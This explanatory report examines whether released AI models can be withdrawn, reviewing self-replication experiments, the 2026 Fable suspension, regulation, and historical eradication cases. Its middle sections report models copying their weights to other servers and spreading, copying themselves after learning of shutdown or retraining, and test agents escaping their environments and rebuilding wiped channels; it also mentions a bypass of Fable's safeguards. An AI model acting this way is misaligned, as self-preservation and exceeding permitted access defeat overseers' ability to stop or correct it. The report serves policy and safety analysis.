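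## Can an AI system be withdrawn after it has been released?

A company that holds every copy of an AI model can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A company that has published a model's weights (its trained parameters) can stop distributing them but cannot remove the copies other people already have. A model that copied itself from computer to computer would be even harder to withdraw, because nobody would have a list of the machines it was running on. So far, the evidence that models can copy themselves this way comes from laboratory tests.

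### A model on its maker's computers

Most people use the leading models as an online service. They send a request, and the company's computers run the model and return the answer. Users never receive the weights, so the company can end everyone's access by no longer answering requests.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government used export controls to forbid access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models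 off for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

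The withdrawal reached every user, whereas American car recalls reach about two thirds of the cars. It worked because Anthropic and a few cloud companies that resell its models controlled all access to the model. Anthropic could also repair the model centrally and return it to everyone at once.

Critics complained that the government had used this power badly. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness, and said the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal tests or agreed thresholds for what made a model too dangerous.

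Withdrawing one AI model does not remove a capability that other models share. Michael Aaron Cody argued in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the export control was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a joint report with another committee (2026), described how quickly rivals can catch up. In September 2026, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Holding back a hosted model may therefore give defenders only a few months to fix the flaws it could exploit.

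A company also cannot take back the answers its model has already given. According to the committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and reproduce their capabilities. If thieves copied a model's weights, the company would no longer control every copy.

### A model that anyone can download

A downloaded model runs without its maker's permission and without an internet connection. If the maker deletes the original file, new users have to find it elsewhere, but existing copies keep working. The maker can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove safeguards. The committees put the cost of removing them from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

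Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when asked. That leaves 100 copies, and any of their owners can put the model back online. The deletions might therefore remove very little of the danger, unlike a recall of faulty cars, which reduces the danger roughly in proportion to the number of cars recalled.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because people around the world can download them within minutes.

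An AI system is easier to withdraw when its users are companies that want to obey the law, but those companies first have to know they are using it. House committees spent seven months examining how American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

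The years and billions of dollars mentioned in the report's foreword refer to replacing telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees' chairs wrote that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Both estimates could be right, because one company might replace a model in months while a whole country took years to find every product that contained it. Companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

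The committees therefore recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. The list would give officials something like the register of owners that makes car recalls possible. They also recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures could end American companies' dependence on Chinese models, but criminals who had downloaded the models would keep their copies.

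### Copying on instruction

To copy itself, an AI system needs to move its weights to another computer, install the software that runs them and start the copy. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could do this in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025). They built 32 systems, each combining a downloadable model with software that let it run commands, and told each one to copy itself to a machine it could already use, without explaining how. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately and responded to requests.

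Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. Larger models did better, with a success rate of 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, and 70% for one with 123 billion. Some of the other 21 systems may also have the ability, since a system that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time.

Pan and colleagues mainly chose downloadable models because an agent cannot copy a hosted model to another machine. An agent that relies on a hosted OpenAI model can copy its own software, but the copy still sends its requests to OpenAI's server. If OpenAI shuts down the server, both the original agent and the copy stop working.

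RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power, extracting a model's weights, starting the model on new machines and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the benchmark's early results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The paper also cites AISI's finding that measured success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the skills had improved only in controlled, simplified environments.

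Scores on separate skills can make the whole task look easier than it is. A system with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested whether an agent could complete the whole sequence of breaking into a test server, installing a working model there and starting it, without human help after the first instruction. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Neither had access to its own weights, so both installed a downloadable model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, copied itself in 33% of runs.

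In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to a second machine, and that copy then attacked a third. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model had spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India.

The servers were easy targets because the researchers had given each one a single simple flaw and none of the defences a real company would have, and had told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding real machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. However, they did not train any model for the task, and a month later Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

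### Copying without instructions

A system that can copy itself may never try to. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the systems' measured skills improved. Most evidence of unprompted copying comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke it.

Pan and colleagues gave AI systems an unrelated task that exposed them to information about plans to shut them down. In some trials, a system copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5% without that training.

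These experiments show that a threat to a model's continued operation or to its goals can lead it to copy itself, but they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. A clean test record also cannot rule out a rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurred in one run in 1,000, testers would have about a 37% chance of missing it in 1,000 trials, yet it would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service with a million daily runs.

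*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in 2026 left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the OpenAI case in September and concluded that, although people had stopped those agents, this did not guarantee that they could control more capable ones. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

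### Surviving while people try to remove it

To last outside a laboratory, a self-copying model would have to keep its copies running while people tried to shut them down. It would need a way to hide, and either the money to rent computing power or the skill to steal it. Air and colleagues did not test whether a model could do this. They ended their chain after three copies, and nobody was trying to find the copies.

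Sceptics argue that an AI system's need for hardware makes its spread easier to stop. A seed needs only soil and water, but a copy of a capable model needs an expensive processor that somebody owns and electricity that somebody pays for. The processor for Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,000 copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, and the strongest models need far more hardware. The model would have to earn or steal the money, and cloud companies could close its accounts. It could avoid the rent by stealing computing power, but few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and their owners have reason to notice an intruder using them.

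The scarcity of suitable hardware can determine whether the system keeps spreading. Suppose each copy can attack 200 machines before someone removes it, 1% of those machines have suitable hardware, and a third of the attacks on suitable machines succeed. The reproduction number, R, is then about 0.67, and the spread dies out. If 3% of the machines were suitable, R would be 2 and the spread would grow.

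Air and colleagues expect the number of suitable machines to grow, because capable models are getting smaller and more organisations are buying the processors needed to run them. They argue that the best consumer graphics cards can already run the smaller Qwen models. Weaker devices could also be useful, as they were to the adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues tested.

The model could copy itself faster than companies usually detect intruders. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days. If every copy made another each hour, one would become 1,024 in ten hours, given enough suitable machines. Defenders could look for the heavy network traffic created by moving an entire model, but companies that work with AI move large models routinely. The agents also varied how they transferred the files, so no single pattern would identify them all.

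Defenders could still erase and restore infected machines, as they can with other worms. Every copy would need a powerful processor, so they would have fewer machines to search. This requirement would help defenders much less if a government or a criminal group willingly supplied the hardware.

### The rules so far

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. Their examples included systems that can copy themselves without explicit human authorisation. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

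The European Union has binding powers over general-purpose AI models. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers tests done before release. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to act when a model escapes from a company's laboratory.

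A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published the framework, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and an analysis in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block one that had no basis in law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the government has created one anyway. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.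 Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge the decision in court.

Two proposals from November 2026 are less specific. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

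| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Prior prohibition or later correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Red line against self-replication | Proposed, with no agreement | Prior prohibition |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force since August | Mostly later correction |
| US framework for the most advanced models | Voluntary and unpublished | Review before release, with no formal power to forbid it |
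| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June | Later correction |
| British proposal | Planned for 2027 | Some of each: checks in advance and reports of incidents afterwards |
| UN Secretary-General's proposal | Awaiting governments | Undecided |

The American framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government therefore reviews only hosted models, which their makers could later withdraw. If a review is meant to catch mistakes that people cannot correct afterwards, it is more valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

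One reason for the omission is that the framework relies on developers' cooperation, and many of the strongest open models come from China. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has pointed out that a country that banned open weights on its own would also have to stop its citizens from downloading models published elsewhere. In the United States, a ban would also raise a constitutional difficulty similar to the one over publishing computer viruses. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system protect free speech regardless.

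### Banning a capability or adapting to it

Advocates of bans on narrow capabilities first consider whether people could learn from a failure. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover has to be prevented, because nobody could use the lesson to do better next time. A narrow ban would also leave most uses of AI unaffected. An author in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews can't be enforced unless governments ban the models that fail, including open ones. The author compares the objection that only bad actors would keep such models to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns."

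Opponents of bans want defenders to have the same tools as attackers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends keeping a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive AI can spread widely, and dropping ineffective export controls. It also argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. They can see requests and close accounts, which a developer who has published weights cannot do. *Responsibility follows control* reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights in 2026, and shares the concern that restrictions might mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories.

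Liability is especially hard to assign when an AI agent chooses its own methods. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a tool or a human agent generally depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took. If an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its user could have foreseen, a court may find that nobody was at fault. They conclude that supervising regulated companies after the event becomes ineffective for managing such risks, and they want regulators to take a more active part.

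A ban on self-replication may also be broader than its advocates hope. Pan and colleagues found the ability only in models that scored above a certain level on a test of general capability. Copying a model requires ordinary skills, such as moving files, installing software and fixing errors, and a developer would struggle to remove these without making the model less useful for programming. Six months before the red-lines appeal, some downloadable models could already copy themselves to an accessible machine, so a ban on that basic ability would have come too late for them.

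Governments could instead ban the release of models that can break into well-defended machines and spread from there. Air and colleagues' results do not show that any model could do this by May 2026. A harder problem is that rivals might not respect the ban. If a Chinese developer published an equally capable model five months later, the ban would only have delayed the spread by five months. That delay would be worthwhile if defenders used it to find and fix flaws.

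The two sides in the dispute over open-weight models agree on more than their slogans suggest. After critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban these models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it and said that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. If testers missed a serious flaw, it would matter more in an open model, because the developer could not take the model offline for three weeks and bring it back with a better filter.

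## Which features signalled that later correction would fail?

The clearest signs that later correction would fail were unseen spread and the lack of a chokepoint where people could stop it. Self-replication alone is a poor guide, because people have eradicated things that could self-replicate, including smallpox and an African mosquito that invaded Brazil. Comparing these two successes with two failures, a rabbit virus in Australia and a virus from a polio vaccine, helps show which features mattered.

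### Eight features and how to score them

Ecologists already score invasive plants in a similar way. In the system of Galera and colleagues, an infestation of less than one hectare scores 1 and one of more than 1,000 hectares scores 5. The comparison here is rougher, so three levels are enough. A high score always means later correction is harder, and medium covers anything between the descriptions of low and high.

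- Copying without upkeep: low if people must build or pay for every copy, high if copies live off whatever they find.
- Growth faster than the response time: low if the number of copies doubles once at most before people can act effectively, high if it doubles ten times or more, which is at least a thousandfold increase.
- Silent spread: low if less than a fifth of spread happens before anyone can detect it, high if more than half does.
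- No release threshold: low if only a large release can take hold, high if a single copy might.
- Adaptation to countermeasures: low if the same countermeasure keeps working, high if people cannot replace countermeasures as fast as they fail.
- No chokepoint: low if one organisation can stop every copy, high if nobody can.
- Published know-how: low if making a copy takes secrets or rare skills, high if anyone with ordinary equipment could do it from public information.
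- Dependent users: low if nobody would miss it, high if many people would resist its removal.

| Feature | Gene drives | Enhanced pathogens | Worms | Autonomous weapons | Copyable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying without upkeep | High: carriers breed | High: hosts pass it on | High: uses other people's machines | Low: factories build each one | Medium: needs costly processors |
| Growth faster than response | Medium: about one doubling a generation | High: vaccines take months | High: seconds to hours | Low: production takes time | High: downloads take minutes |
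| Silent spread | High: carriers can look normal | Medium: varies by pathogen | Medium: some are noisy | Medium: autonomy is hard to see | High: copies can run offline |
| No release threshold | High: a few carriers may do | High: one infected worker | High: one machine | Low: one drone starts nothing | High: one upload |
| Adaptation | Low: resistance hinders the drive | High: mutation | Medium: AI worms vary their attacks | Medium: armies update software | High: users can retrain it |
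| No chokepoint | High: none in the wild | High: none outside the laboratory | Medium: some need a central service | High: common commercial parts | Low if hosted, high if published |
| Published know-how | Medium: needs a specialised laboratory | Medium: needs skill and equipment | High: ordinary programming | Medium: needs trained software | High: anyone can run a download |
| Dependent users | Low: nobody uses one yet | Low: nobody needs a release | Low: mostly criminals | High: armies | High: companies build it into products |

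Some cells cover a wide range. An escaped SARS virus would score low for silent spread, while HIV would score high. The AI column describes models in general use, but companies can find even their own tests hard to monitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents under test in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic found similar incidents of its own only by going back through about 141,000 test transcripts.

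Adding up the high scores would be misleading. Gene drives and worms have four each, but only the computers have backups.

### Two that people stopped

Smallpox infected an estimated 50 million people a year in the 1950s. In 1959 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate it, but made limited progress until a better-funded programme began in 1967. Health workers gradually shifted from relying on vaccinating whole populations to finding cases, isolating the patients, and vaccinating their contacts.

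The last smallpox outbreaks were in Somalia, where the disease reappeared in 1976 after an apparent absence of 14 years. Khan, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, transcribed the records of 3,255 cases. Field staff increased from 381 in March 1977 to 3,301 in June. Anyone who reported the first case in an outbreak could earn 200 Somali shillings once a laboratory confirmed it, and the health worker who verified the case earned the same. The last known natural case occurred in October 1977.

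*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists the features that made eradication possible. The virus infected only people, so no animal could reintroduce it, and it did not persist in people who had recovered. Health workers could easily recognise the disease, and a single dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. Smallpox therefore scores low for silent spread and for adaptation. But it had no release threshold, since one traveller could start a new outbreak. Investigators also never found out how it had returned to Somalia.

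The mosquito reached the Brazilian port of Natal by early 1930, probably on a French mail plane or ship from Dakar. *Tackling the unfolding Anopheles stephensi crisis in Africa* reports that an entomologist, Raymond Shannon, found its larvae three weeks after it arrived. *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil* (Griffing, Tauil and colleagues, 2015) reports that workers then cleared the mosquito from Natal with an insecticide. But the work stopped in 1932 because Fred Soper of the Rockefeller Foundation could not interest the foundation or the Brazilian authorities in a larger campaign. By then the mosquito had moved 115 miles up the coast.

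The mosquito spread with little notice for six years. In 1938 it contributed to a malaria epidemic that killed at least 14,000 people in eight months, and by January 1939 it occupied about 12,000 square miles. President Getúlio Vargas created a new malaria service, which Soper ran with some 4,000 guards. They mapped the area from the air, treated standing water, sprayed houses and fumigated the cars and trains that left. One car avoided fumigation by taking a back road and carried mosquitoes miles into uninfested territory. The campaign still worked, and its staff found the last larvae on 14 November 1940.

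The surroundings greatly helped efforts to remove the mosquito. It bred fast and needed no help from people, but the dry interior confined it to the coast and river valleys, and it had few places to breed in the dry season. Genetic tests on museum specimens later suggested that the species was adapted to dry country and might have struggled in the wetter regions around north-eastern Brazil anyway.

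### Two that got away

In 1995 Australian researchers were testing rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in pens on Wardang Island, 4 km off the coast of South Australia. They hoped to use it against introduced rabbits, a serious pest. The virus kills most adult rabbits within days.

Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the virus's escape from the island in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*. The virus began to spread between pens on 23 September and reached the mainland around 1 October, but nobody found a dead rabbit there until 12 October. By 22 October, and possibly as early as 12 October, it was at least 250 km from the island. It advanced 2 to 9 km a day, far faster than rabbits could have carried it. Flies probably spread it. Rabbit numbers across Australia fell by 60%.

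Officials had prepared for an escape with a carefully designed plan called Operation Garter, but it failed to contain the virus, according to *Australia's War against Rabbits* (Effler, 2015), a review of a book about the virus. In 1997 somebody illegally released the virus in New Zealand. Farmers there reportedly put infected rabbits through blenders and spread the mixture on carrot bait while their government was trying to control the outbreak.

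The polio case was closer to a product recall. Oral polio vaccine contains weakened live viruses, which vaccinated children can pass on. Where too few people are immune, these viruses can keep circulating and regain the ability to paralyse. In April 2016, after the wild type 2 virus had disappeared, countries switched to an oral vaccine without the type 2 strain so that the vaccine strain would die out too.

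Type 2 poliovirus from the vaccine did not die out after the switch. A draft evaluation published by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2024) called the switch "an unqualified failure" and counted 53 countries that type 2 vaccine-derived viruses had since infected or reinfected. *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread* attributes 3,120 polio cases in 75 outbreaks to these viruses between May 2016 and September 2023. Countries were supposed to collect and destroy leftover vaccine within three months, but several still had some after the deadline. According to an annex from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2024), the leftovers probably started a number of outbreaks and were key to the overall failure.

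### Which features made the difference?

| Feature | Smallpox (stopped) | Mosquito in Brazil (stopped) | Rabbit virus (got away) | Type 2 vaccine virus (got away) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying without upkeep | High | High | High | High |
| Growth faster than response | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Silent spread | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No release threshold | High | High | High | Medium |
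| Adaptation | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| No chokepoint | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Published know-how | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Dependent users | Low | Low | High | Medium |

Silent spread distinguishes the failures from the successes. A smallpox patient had an obvious rash, whereas most people infected with polio have no symptoms, so a vaccine virus can circulate for months before it paralyses anyone. The mosquito scores medium for silent spread because anyone who searched the pools could find its larvae, but hardly anyone did for six years. This fits Fraser's condition for controlling outbreaks, though the evidence from insect pests is weaker. *Eradicating the large white butterfly from New Zealand* cites an analysis of 672 attempts to eradicate insects and similar animals, in which programmes without sophisticated means of detection seldom succeeded. That effect was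 no longer statistically significant when the analysts excluded two species that people can lure into scented traps. New Zealanders had no such trap for the butterfly and eradicated it by searching.

The chokepoint score also separates the successful corrections from the failures. No single facility controlled smallpox or the mosquito, but smallpox needed human hosts, and the mosquito needed water in a dry region. The sea did not contain the rabbit virus, because flies carried it across. The polio vaccine had a chokepoint while its manufacturers held it, but not after they shipped it to clinics around the world. A recall of influenza samples in 2005 worked because the suppliers knew which laboratories had them.

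Nobody wanted to keep smallpox or the mosquito, but farmers in New Zealand wanted the rabbit virus so much that they spread it themselves. Australia began using it deliberately in 1996, so its failure to remove the virus was partly a choice. The problem with polio was mostly carelessness, as some of the clinics that had relied on the old vaccine kept using it after the switch.

Adaptation fits the pattern less well than its scores suggest. Although the vaccine virus did harm because it had changed, the rabbit virus escaped unchanged and evolved later, which helped it persist. *Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia* (Hall, Mahar and colleagues, 2015) reported a variant that can partly overcome rabbits' immunity to older strains.

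Copying without upkeep and the lack of a release threshold are reasons to worry about an escape, but they do not distinguish the cases where correction failed from those where it worked. Smallpox and the mosquito had both features, and correction still worked. Published know-how has hardly been tested as a signal, because nobody designed smallpox or the mosquito. It played a role only in New Zealand, which suggests that it matters most when some people want to bring back what was removed. Even if a campaign removed every infected rabbit, a farmer with a frozen carcass could reintroduce the disease.

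### What people could see at the time

A feature is a useful warning only if people notice it before they lose control. Officials recognised the danger from leftover polio vaccine, and the plan for the switch required countries to destroy it. *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation* (Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson, 2016) modelled the outbreaks that using it by mistake could cause. Officials also knew that the virus could spread silently, but they had less information than they needed. According to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*, environmental samples taken in Nigeria in March 2016 contained type 2 vaccine-derived virus. The laboratory results arrived only in late April, when the switch was about to happen or already under way.

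The role of flies in spreading the rabbit virus was much harder to foresee. Researchers had tested the virus in quarantine for several years, mainly to check that it infected only rabbits. Its escape, rather than these tests, drew attention to insects.

In Brazil, experts with much the same facts disagreed. The Rockefeller Foundation predicted in 1930 that the mosquito would probably stay close to Natal, though it saw some risk of spread by ship, plane, car or train. Soper sent the health department a telegram that read "Poor Brazil". But even Soper recognised the best place to stop the mosquito only afterwards, when he claimed that 15 or 20 men could have blocked the narrow passages it had taken to the interior.

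It was also hard to predict that smallpox would be one of the easy cases. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, recounts that the head of the World Health Organization wanted an American to run the programme so that the Americans would be blamed when it failed. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* credits field studies made during the campaign with showing how the disease behaved in different conditions and which methods contained it best. Some of what is now known about why smallpox could be eradicated therefore comes from the campaign itself.

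Between 1988 and 1992, the International Task Force for Disease Eradication tried to make such judgements in advance. It reviewed 94 diseases, assessing whether eradication was scientifically feasible separately from whether governments and the public would support it. *Evaluation of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* (Sadiq, Kajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the task force found six diseases that people could potentially eradicate with existing tools, including polio, mumps and Guinea worm. More than 30 years later, all six still exist. Favourable features are evidently not enough, so a list of them is more reliable for predicting failure than success.

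### The thing itself and its surroundings

Speed, stealth and the ability to mutate are properties of the thing that spreads. Governments can change its surroundings, including how many people hold copies and how strong the responding institutions are. Two of the eight features depend on both the thing and its surroundings. A government cannot slow a virus's natural growth, but it can respond faster, and how much of the spread goes undetected depends partly on how hard people look for it.

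The Brazilian campaign is good evidence that circumstances affect whether correction succeeds, because the same mosquito escaped control in 1932 but was eliminated in 1940. It occupied a far larger area by the second campaign, which should have made it harder to remove. But an epidemic had frightened the government into acting, and Soper now had money, staff and authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues use a definition under which people have control only if somebody can notice a serious problem, object, stop it and undo the damage. In 1932 Soper could notice the problem and object, but he had no means of stopping the mosquito.

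In 1967, people changed how they searched for smallpox and how much they spent on eradicating it, and the governments supporting them changed too, but the virus itself did not become easier to eradicate either. Cohen notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the programme in the middle of the Cold War.

Larger studies of pests have had similar results. Pluess and colleagues analysed 173 campaigns and found that the species' traits mattered little compared with the place and circumstances of the outbreak. Campaigns in greenhouses succeeded 91.7% of the time. When the infested area was larger than 4,905 hectares, 46.6% of campaigns succeeded if they began within 11 months of someone noticing the problem, and 15.2% did if they began later.

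An organism's traits may still matter. Pluess and colleagues had no good way to compare traits such as body size across viruses, insects and trees, and they suspected that traits would matter more in comparisons within one group. They could not properly test the effect of institutions either, because the ratings of coordination varied too little. Of the 148 campaigns with a rating, 120 were called well functioning and only one was said to have no coordination. Those ratings may also be too favourable if people were rating their own campaigns.

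For the five technologies, governments can most easily change the scores for chokepoints, know-how and dependent users. They can influence whether a developer publishes a model's weights or an army reorganises itself around autonomous drones, but mostly before those decisions are made. Once the weights are on thousands of computers, governments can no longer create a chokepoint.

### Fast with a chokepoint, slow without one

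Speed alone did not determine any of these outcomes. The npm worm of 2025 spread quickly, but GitHub could block it at the registry every copy had to pass through. The Oregon bentgrass spread over years, yet nobody has got rid of it.

A fast-spreading technology can be easier to stop than a slow one if its spread depends on a single point of control. Suppose each copy of a worm would infect 20 others, but every infection has to pass through one service, which blocks 99% of them. Each copy then infects only 0.2 others on average, and the outbreak soon ends. Now suppose a weed scattered over thousands of properties grows by 30% a year, and crews destroy a fifth of it each year. The weed still grows by 4% a year (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04), so it takes about 18 years to double, but the crews can never stop work.

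Slammer and the rabbit virus spread fast and had no usable chokepoint, and in both cases the response came after most of the spread had happened. The vaccine virus spread less dramatically. Half of its outbreaks had five cases or fewer, according to *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns*, but new ones kept appearing, and one grew to 578 cases. It escaped control because of many small lapses in detection and because too many refrigerators held the vaccine.

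In both failures, the technology spread silently and had no chokepoint. Neither success combined the two. Without a chokepoint, people have to find the copies one by one, and silent spread prevents them from finding enough. Gene drives and published AI models score high on both features. A hosted model has a chokepoint because its maker can cut off every user, as Anthropic did in June 2026. An enhanced pathogen would have no chokepoint once outside the laboratory, so correction would depend heavily on whether people spread it before they felt ill.

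Autonomous weapons do not fit this pattern, because they do not copy themselves. They score high on lacking a chokepoint and having dependent users, which together make correction difficult in a different way. People could find and scrap the weapons, but the armies that own them would not want to give them up.

### How much can four cases prove?

Four cases are very few for testing eight features. If the features had nothing to do with the outcomes, and a coin toss decided whether each case scored high or low on each one, any given feature would have a one in 16 chance of being low in both successes and high in both failures. The chance that at least one of the eight would fit this pattern is about 40%. Four features fit it here, which would seldom happen by luck. But anyone scoring the cases already knows how they turned out, and this can bias the scores. Someone who knows that the rabbit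 virus escaped, for example, will find it easy to rate it as stealthy.

The successes are not typical either. *Challenges to global measles eradication* lists three diseases that the World Health Assembly has targeted for global eradication: malaria in 1955, smallpox in 1959 and polio in 1988. Of these, only smallpox has been eradicated. The five technologies are even less representative, since people study them because they are worrying. Many other things that could spread have probably died out without anyone writing a paper about them.

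Sometimes it is unclear whether a correction worked. California and the US Department of Agriculture have declared success in all of several hundred programmes against fruit flies, because nobody had caught one for three fly generations. *From trickle to flood* accepts that these declarations met the legal standard but argues that hidden populations may have survived. If so, silent spread can make a failure look like a success, and a study that counted official declarations would underestimate how much silent spread matters.

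Governments also chose how to regulate the five technologies partly on the basis of these features. They restricted gene drives early because a release looked irreversible, and they left worms to later correction partly because most of the damage looked repairable. Any difference in results between the two regimes therefore reflects which technologies governments assigned to each, as well as the effects of the regimes themselves.

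Gene drives have no outcome to compare with their high scores, which come from models and caged insects. A drive in the wild might spread better or worse than the models predict. Researchers had also tested the rabbit virus in laboratories for years, but they learned how far flies could carry it only when it appeared on the mainland.

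## Do bans made in advance hold?

When nobody can correct a release, a ban helps only if people obey it. Governments have mostly obeyed bans on weapons they thought they could do without. But the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons for almost two decades, and other countries could not prove it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, partly because his government thought the weapons had little use on the battlefield. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons, though they may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective work, such as testing vaccines. No inspectors check whether they comply. Several countries had already developed such weapons, though armies had seldom used them, so the Convention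 was only partly a ban made in advance.

The Soviet Union joined the Convention while it was expanding its own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet leaders wanted to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. Some of the pressure for this came from biologists who knew their field had fallen behind and stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to win support for it.

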